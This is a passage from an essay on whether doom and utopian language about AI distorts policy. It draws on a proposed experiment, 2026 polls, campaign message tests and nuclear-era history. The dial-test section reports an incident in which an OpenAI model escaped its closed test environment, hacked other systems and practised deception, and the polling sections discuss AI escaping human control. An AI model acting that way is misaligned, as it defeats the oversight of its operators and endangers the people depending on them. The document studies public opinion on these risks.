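| Silva Luna and colleagues | Progress or risk; human-like or machine-like cues | No | Partly | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental benefits or costs | No | No | No |
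| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech | No | No | No |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Personal story, experts' story or unrelated writing | No | No | No |
| Schiff and Schiff | Story, expert information or neither | No | No | Yes |

None of these experiments varies apocalyptic or utopian wording while keeping the facts the same, and the only one with policymakers as participants included no message about doom or utopia. The distortion claim is about how such wording affects policymakers, so its central step remains untested.

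A suitable experiment would begin with a warning that covers all five distinctions. A plain version might read: "In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. One route is a system that escapes its operators' control. Nobody could reverse the outcome. Requiring tests for deception before release would make it less likely." An eschatological version would state the same facts in a different register: "Humanity is nearing its last threshold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would end the human story by 2100. A system could slip from its makers' hands, and there would be no morning after. Requiring tests for deception before release would make that day less likely to come."

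Because changing a message's style can also change its content, the researchers would first show both versions to other people and ask them to list the factual claims. They would keep a pair only if the lists matched. They would also need matching versions of a promise, such as a cure for most cancers, with its own odds, date, cause and conditions.

Half the participants would then read texts with these details and half would read texts without them. This would separate two complaints that critics conflate, that apocalyptic language keeps people from noticing details on the page and that apocalyptic texts tend to leave the details out. If readers of the eschatological version with the details did as well as readers of the plain version with them, the problem would be the omissions, and a writer could correct it by adding a few sentences without toning anything down.

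The questions afterwards should measure understanding before worry. Participants could state the odds of the harm, what would cause it, by when, whether anyone could reverse it, and what would reduce it. They could then choose which of three bills addressed the danger they had read about: controls on laboratory supplies, tests for deception, or income support for displaced workers. Somebody who picks laboratory controls after reading about an escaped system has confused misuse with loss of control. A proper test of the distraction hypothesis could ask participants to divide 100 hours of committee time between extinction, fraud, bias and job losses, so that more time for one meant less for another.

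The design could also borrow from Sunstein's study of arsenic in water. Half the readers would see a risk of 3% and half a risk of 0.38%, the forecasters' figure in the same tournament. If readers of the plain version want to spend much more against the higher risk, but readers of the eschatological version want to spend about the same against either, the eschatological wording has made people neglect probability.

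Finding enough participants would be the hard part. As a rule of thumb, the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. If the wording had an effect of 0.29, the average for fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, comparing two versions would take about 190 people per group, or 380 in total. Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states. Splitting 129 people into two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.5 or larger, which is more than most messages achieve, and the full design has more than two groups.

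Experiments could recruit local officials, who are far more numerous than state legislators. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, used a national survey of local and state officials to study whether they change their positions in response to expert evidence. Legislative staff, who read most of the briefing papers, would be another useful group.

Adam Zelizer used a more efficient method, described in an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and briefed each one on four bills picked at random from a list of 16. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others, which reduced the effect of differences between legislators. A researcher could use this method to study warnings by giving each legislator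 short briefings on AI, pandemics, solar storms and dam failures, and choosing at random which ones to write in apocalyptic language.

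## Opinion polls and campaign message tests

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so opinion polls are the best guide to how people understand the danger. Americans have heard both doom and utopian messages about AI for years, and pollsters keep asking them what they fear and what they want the government to do. The answers show whether people who have heard both kinds of message still see terrorists using chatbots and AI escaping human control as separate dangers, and whether their fear affects their politics.

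### How many people fear extinction

The share of the public that sees AI as a possible threat to humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults Politico polled earlier that month saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

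The low figure comes from The Argument, a magazine that polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
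| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Almost certain that it could | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

These answers are consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely, which is roughly the attitude Price recommends. If people do judge the likelihood of a disaster separately from its severity, polls would show many more people concerned about extinction than expecting it. The evidence that they do is weak, though, because different people answered the questions, and a wave of extinction warnings in September came between The Argument's poll and the other two.

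The word "could" is a problem here too, as it was for readers of intelligence reports. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and the answer is yes unless such a threat is impossible. Landymore calls the 17% in Politico's poll fatalistic, but a person who is almost certain that AI *could* wipe out humanity may not expect it to happen. If they do expect it, they are far more pessimistic than most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

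Headlines simplified the answers further. Landymore's described a majority as "terrified", although people who see a moderate chance of something may not be terrified of it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what appears to be the same result as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was closer to what people said.

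### Which danger worries people more

Quinnipiac also asked respondents which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm. The public therefore ranked misuse above loss of control, soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. If doom messages had led people to see every cause of catastrophe as the same, more respondents should have struggled to answer.

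The 33% comes from a ranking, so it does not measure how many people fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in the network's own September poll, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The ranking changes when pollsters offer a different alternative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control leaned towards the economy.

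All these results are limited evidence against the distortion claim, because the pollsters drew the distinction themselves and asked people to pick one side. Many people who can choose between misuse and loss of control when both are named might not think of the difference when they hear that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac also had no earlier reading for its question, so nobody can tell whether the September warnings made people more or less likely to choose the rogue machine.

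Some poll questions combine different dangers, which makes the answers hard to interpret. In October 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. Someone worried about only the weapons or only the blackmail would say yes, and it is unclear whether a criminal or the AI itself would do the blackmailing. A legislator could not tell from the result whether voters wanted controls on laboratory supplies or better tests of chatbots. The question is ambiguous even though it contains no apocalyptic language.

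For some remedies, voters care less about whether a person or the AI itself caused the harm. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked voters when an AI company should face major fines. Support was 70% if the company's AI gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 43% if it gave a student wrong answers. Voters evidently considered how bad the harm was, and held the company responsible whoever or whatever caused it. That is reasonable for a power cut, but fines are no help with extinction because they could not be imposed afterwards.

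### What people want the government to do

Polls show broad public support for controls on AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% ranked safety above staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% ranked them the other way. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

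Support for stopping AI development is much harder to pin down. It has ranged from 21% to about 65% in polls taken within a year of each other:

| Poll | What people could choose | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
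| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, or continuing because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter for a pause, asked a poll question that gave people little reason to say no. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, so many people who would accept a pause evidently prefer a milder option when offered one. CBS News also concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

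The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. It tested a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. These answers are consistent with ranking standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A campaigner who quotes only the 63% therefore presents a second choice as a demand for prohibition.

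In the same survey, 82% agreed, when asked to agree or disagree, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Yet 79% did not choose the temporary ban when they could have standards instead. If everybody answered both questions, at least 61% agreed with the conditional halt but did not choose the temporary ban. The views can be reconciled, since a system more powerful than today's need not be smarter than humans. Still, people could cite accurate figures from this survey to claim either that the public supports a halt or that it doesn't.

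Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate support, because people tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them. That is one reason to be careful with the institute's most quoted result, that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, and the institute lists very different possibilities, from licensing specialised chips to withdrawing access to a model or cutting the power to a data centre. People who agreed were supporting a goal, and legislators would still have to decide how to achieve it.

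The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters who had signed up to online panels, and adjusted the results to match the electorate. The AP-NORC poll used a better method, drawing people at random from a panel that NORC had recruited to represent the country. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that no adjustment can correct, so a difference of a few points between two such polls means little. A drop from 63% to 21% among the same kind of volunteers, over the same two days, is too large to explain that way.

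### Worried, but about other things more

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

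It is easy to say "likely" to a pollster, and some of these people may only have been expressing a general dislike of AI. Witte's theory offers another possible explanation. It predicts that people who see a grave threat and no remedy will put it out of their minds. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, brought up the film *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was self-driving trucks. His remark fits the pattern Witte describes, though one man's remark can't establish a theory.

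Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court ended it. Yank-Jacobs fears that it will take a crisis to raise AI's importance in the same way.

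AI seems a higher priority in polls that ask only about it than in polls that compare it with other issues. In a Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, people rated AI regulation as urgent, and in the AI Policy Institute's survey 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. These questions measure whether people care about AI once it is mentioned, which is different from salience. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

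The published September results do not show whether the new warnings changed this, because they cover worry and policy but do not rank AI against other issues. General opinion seems to have moved little. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026), and in September 53% said so. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters already favoured careful development over a race with countries such as China.

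Opinion about the speed of AI is harder to track over time. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and the AP-NORC poll found 64% in late September. The two figures are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results took a side. Among people who took a side in February, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, so the similar totals could hide a fall. The difference could also come entirely from the wording of the questions.

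### The partisan gap

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry about AI causing the end of humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026, after three years of warnings that had reached both groups, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

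Politico's September poll found a smaller gap. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. They differed more about what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supporting a pause.

The partisan gap over the speed of AI development may be growing. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, in the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought so. In between, the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had opposed one, saying China would gain. Republicans may have followed Trump, but the two pollsters recruit people differently, so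 part of the apparent change may come from that difference.

Even so, the parties agree on most specific measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats were five points more likely than Republicans to want the off switch, and five points more likely to want Congress to deal with the risk of losing control. The parties did not differ on mandatory testing before release. Republicans were more likely to support restricting exports of AI to adversaries, by 72% to 61%.

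Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about regulation in general. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Many Republicans seem to dislike the idea of regulation but accept specific rules when they hear them described. If so, a message that proposes a specific rule has a political advantage, as well as a practical one, over a warning that ends with a call for "regulation".

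### What campaigns find when they test messages

The most detailed public test of AI warnings is by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public care about AI risk, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. The authors consider extinction a real danger and want a public movement for regulation.

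In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times, and the researchers scored the messages by how often people picked them as most or least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

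Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk did worst. Weapons of mass destruction came in between, which matches Quinnipiac's poll, where more people feared misuse than autonomous AI. However, the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

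The test measures only how messages compare with one another, so a theme that comes last may still persuade people, just less than the other five do. Three sentences also can't represent everything people might say about extinction, and one bad sentence can pull down a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a line about an AI therapist making its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst.

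The results also don't show what people would go on to do. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. The strongest theme in the test might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember things better when they can connect them to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms on AI. The claim that people avoid thinking about death is hard to reconcile with the research on fear appeals and with Roniger's experiment. Personal connection seems the better explanation, and Powell's small study of threats to family and nation gives it some support.

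They recommend starting with harms that people already recognise and later extending the laws to other risks. Outrage about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and a government could later use the same rules and staff against catastrophic risks. They admit that the process could stop at age limits. Catastrophic risks would also require new tests, because checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not detect deception or self-copying. A persuasive message about jobs or children can describe those harms specifically and still give no guidance on the one campaigners fear most.

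### Incidents, executives and miracles

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of longer scripts in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show which lines they like or dislike. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

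The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems and practised deception in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident, which most participants had not heard about. The change had what the firm calls "a sizable persuasive effect", and many people were horrified.

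Unlike an authority's opinion, a real event gives an audience a cause and a sequence of steps. It is also evidence about likelihood, because something that has happened must be possible. But it is evidence about only part of the danger. Escaping a test environment is one of the abilities that loss of control requires, and extinction requires much more. The participants filled in the rest from *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Engagious had encouraged this by mentioning science fiction and Hollywood in the new script.

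The comparison between the rounds is also rough. Engagious changed other parts of the script, for example replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, so the incident may not account for all of the difference. Many people seem to distrust the AI industry but believe its warnings that its product is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet only 26% of Politico's respondents thought those leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

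In the first round of dial tests, people supported the six safety measures in the script, including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. As in the party figures, conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation". If the wider public responds the same way, campaigners for such laws may not need to convince anybody that humanity could die out. But a worldwide halt makes little sense to someone who does not believe in the catastrophe.

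Utopian messages did badly. Engagious also played listeners a "techno-optimistic" script, and they didn't believe many of its promises about health, long life, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, and they did not accept it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

Toscano and Stone found something similar with real quotations. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. In January 2026, they surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in six mostly Republican states. They removed the speakers' names so that people would judge the words.

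| Speaker | Main point | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | Not given |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% | Not given |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | The United States must clear away red tape so that its companies win | 35% | 21% |
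| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

Altman promises large benefits and explains that they would come through science and productivity. Andreessen promises even more without giving a mechanism, and his statement drew far more disagreement. The CBS poll likewise found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but pessimistic overall. The ranking deserves little weight, because the quotations differ in subject, length and tone, and hardly anybody could object to moral discernment. Still, the evidence is consistent enough to cast doubt on the half of the distortion claim that says utopian language hides the conditions and the odds. It can't do much to hide them from people who don't believe it, though legislators and investors may be easier to persuade.

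### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard survey questioned an audience before and after it heard the doom message at length. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist there, who put counterarguments to him. Soares and Kestin ran the survey themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 180 people attended and 89 completed the survey both times.

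The median estimate of a catastrophe's probability rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that jump is largely due to the answer format. People chose among seven ranges, and the person in the middle moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The average rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

The people who changed were mostly newcomers. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will find human values easier to understand. This is a guess, since there were only ten experts, and they may instead have heard all of it before.

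The survey was poorly suited to testing the distortion claim because it measured how likely people thought the catastrophe was and how confident they felt, but not what they thought would cause it or what they would do about it. People have far more chance to learn those things from an hour of argument than from a headline, and a couple of extra questions would have shown whether they had.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Agreement was 93% before the talk and 96% after it. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023 the figure was 70%, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates it was about 40%. Opinion had probably shifted by 2026, but people who chose to attend an evening talk on human extinction were already likely to agree that preventing it should be a priority.

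## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: fear and promise after 1945

Nuclear energy provides the longest record of how countries respond to decades of warnings of doom and promises of paradise, which a survey on one evening cannot show. Since 1945 people have described the atom both as the end of civilisation and as the start of a golden age, and governments have had time to act on what they heard. No experiment has tested the last step of the distortion claim, that such language makes policy worse. The nuclear record bears on that step but can't settle the question, because there is no second Cold War with calmer language to compare it with.

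### Images older than the bomb

In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), the historian Spencer Weart argues that visions of atomic ruin and atomic paradise grew out of the same older images. People were already telling both kinds of story in the early 1900s, long before physicists discovered nuclear fission.

In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford discovered that radioactive atoms turn into other elements. Soddy called this "transmutation", the alchemists' word for making gold, and Rutherford begged him to drop it in case people took them for alchemists. Soddy later calculated that a pint bottle of uranium held enough energy to drive an ocean liner from London to Sydney and back. By 1908 he was writing that people who could transmute matter would make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden", but he also feared vast explosions.

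The few known facts about radioactivity did not support any of this language. Weart traces it to ideas Soddy already had, such as the chemist Marcellin Berthelot's prediction that the earth would be a garden by the year 2000. Scientists also had reason to repeat the promises because they needed money and students, and newspapers wanted striking stories. In 1934 the science editor of the *New York Times* predicted that one building the size of a small post office could supply the whole United States with atomic energy.

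Disaster stories have an equally long history. Crease notes in *Nuclear fear revisited* that the plots Weart collected resemble tales from before there was much technology. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Nuclear Fear*, a review of the first edition, Weart thinks this archaic imagery distracts people from the real problems of a suspect technology. His view is close to the distortion claim made decades later in the AI debate.

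Soddy is better evidence than most of the AI texts for the first step of the claim, that doom and utopia share a language, because he drew both futures from one discovery. But his case also shows that we can learn little about a danger from the origin of the image used to describe it. A sceptic in 1908 could fairly have said that Soddy's explosions came out of legend, but would have been wrong to ignore them.

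### Promises, and a clock

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower described the danger of atomic war, then proposed that governments give some of their bomb material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised far more in September 1954, when he told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", know famine only as history and live much longer. Six months earlier, he had told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

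Eisenhower's promise included a mechanism and an institution. Strauss gave no costs and no timeframe more specific than the lifetime of his listeners' children. Nuclear power did become a major source of electricity, but it never became too cheap to meter. Even Eisenhower's more careful promise made peaceful nuclear technology sound easier to separate from weapons than it was. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

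The best-known warning is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project scientists and others, has published since 1947. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes midnight as "the imagery of apocalypse", so the apocalyptic language is deliberate. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the hands each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the Science and Security Board moved them from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been.

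UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons the clock moved closer to midnight. The discussion of AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) includes chatbots' tendency to invent facts, a far less serious problem than the end of civilisation.

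The Clock does badly on the five distinctions. Its current setting of 85 seconds to midnight does not represent a length of time or a probability, and it combines causes of catastrophe that need different remedies. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Taken literally, the current setting means the world is about five times closer to catastrophe than it was then, which is hard to believe, at least of nuclear war. The Board moves the hands according to whether governments have acted against the dangers, so the Clock is more useful as a verdict on policy than as a forecast. For example, the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes in 1963, after a treaty limited nuclear tests.

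### What people can make and what they can imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the trouble with nuclear weapons was a failure of imagination. He used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine. Dawsey (2026) quotes him writing in 1956 that people can bomb hundreds of thousands "but cannot sufficiently mourn them". *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* describes related gaps between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience.

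In a passage from his "Commandments in the Atomic Age" reproduced on the website Aphelis, Anders writes that those who control the apocalypse are "fundamentally incompetent" too, because they cannot picture it any better than anyone else. If he is right, a minister could read a briefing that gave every probability, cause and date and still not grasp what it described. Apocalyptic language might then help people understand a danger, contrary to what the distortion claim predicts.

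Surveys from the Cold War partly support him. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. When asked what nuclear war would be like, Americans gave about twice as many abstract answers ("Death. Destruction. Chaos.") as concrete ones. They also described ruined buildings more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering.

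On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most Americans expected to die if one came. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most took no action, not even signing a petition. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who knows that she has a one-third chance of dying and goes on with her normal life.

The people who campaigned pictured nuclear war more concretely and thought about it for several minutes a day. They also believed that citizens could prevent it, which most ordinary people didn't. Imagination may therefore matter less than Anders thought, and believing that citizens can prevent nuclear war may matter more, although the surveys can't show whether picturing it vividly led people to campaign or resulted from campaigning.

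In September 2026, when newspapers were comparing AI with the bomb, Mudd applied Anders's idea to AI in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. People can picture nuclear war as mushroom clouds, but they hear about loss of control over AI in terms of model behaviour and probabilities. Mudd adds that the people building AI can easily imagine the rewards. That would give readers a clearer picture of paradise than of catastrophe, but Engagious's listeners were horrified by the escaped OpenAI model and didn't believe the promises of paradise.

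### A film for 100 million people

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both superpowers to making and deploying new weapons, held viewing parties to recruit supporters. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and some doctors cleared the next day's appointments to help distressed viewers, but helplines received few calls. In a telephone survey of parents the next night, *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) found that children had not been very upset overall, though older children were more upset than younger ones.

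Researchers had prepared for the broadcast. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after it on the same evening. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks beforehand and went back to them afterwards. Together with the other studies in Fiske's review, they give a consistent picture on most points:

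| What researchers measured | After the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Time spent thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded within several weeks |
| Expectations about shelter, food, medical care and rebuilding | Became much bleaker |
| Wish to survive a nuclear war | Fell |
| Belief that one's own political action could help | Fell in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey; no change in Fiske's review |
| Intention to act against nuclear war | Rose |
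| Support for a freeze | No change |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

Schofield and Pavelchak call the reactions "depressive" because people felt more passive and less able to make a difference. Witte's theory of fear predicts that such people will avoid the subject, but their intention to act increased. Stating an intention takes little effort, however, and those who did contact antinuclear groups mostly wanted information.

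None of the researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film or skip it. Many of the changes appeared in people who hadn't watched it, so the weeks of controversy in the press probably had as much effect as the film. Crossen and colleagues also found that Americans rallied round President Ronald Reagan, even though the film's director thought he was attacking Reagan's policies.

The film's omissions may explain this. The Defense Department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, and the producers gave up official help rather than agree. They also dropped a reference to the American missiles then on their way to Europe. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film did not address "how do you prevent such a catastrophe?" Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that it showed why America needed to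 deter its enemies, while freeze campaigners took it as proof that the arms race had to stop. Viewers could see the film as support for either policy, and most kept the view they already held.

Viewers did learn what the film showed. Reagan officials had told the public that nuclear war was survivable, and one had said everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". After the film, people had far less faith in shelters and recovery. This suggests that vivid depictions of doom can teach people how severe a danger is without teaching them anything about its causes or remedies. Critics made roughly the same complaint about the one-sentence AI statement of 2023.

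There are other explanations. Fiske notes that about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for support to rise, and that television rarely changes political opinions. Polls around *Amerika*, a series about life under Soviet occupation, also found almost no change, according to a column by the conservative writer George Weigel (EPPC, 1987). Before the series, 45% thought military spending was too high, and 42% of those who watched thought so afterwards. Nobody tested a version of *The Day After* that included a remedy.

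### Milk, teeth and the test ban

A narrower worry had more visible results 20 years earlier. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* describes how Japanese officials tried to reassure shoppers by testing tuna against very strict limits, but found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic.

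Much of the argument came to focus on strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body stores in bones and teeth much as it stores calcium. In 1956 official scientific committees in America and Britain agreed that the genetic damage was small but disagreed about cancer. Between 1958 and 1960 scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales tested local food themselves and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that they had too little scientific evidence for their assurances.

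In St. Louis, a citizens' committee and scientists from Washington University collected more than 300,000 baby teeth and gave children badges that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. A physician from the university presented the results to the US Senate in support of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Mangano runs a group that studies the leftover teeth, so he has a stake in their importance, but researchers in several European countries also found that strontium-90 levels rose sharply during testing and fell sharply after the treaty.

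The fallout campaign had most of what the film lacked. Its cause was specific, the harm was already under way, and stopping the tests would stop new contamination. It was weakest on likelihood, because nobody knew how many people would fall ill. A 2002 federal estimate put the total at about 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States, a serious toll but far smaller than that of a nuclear war.

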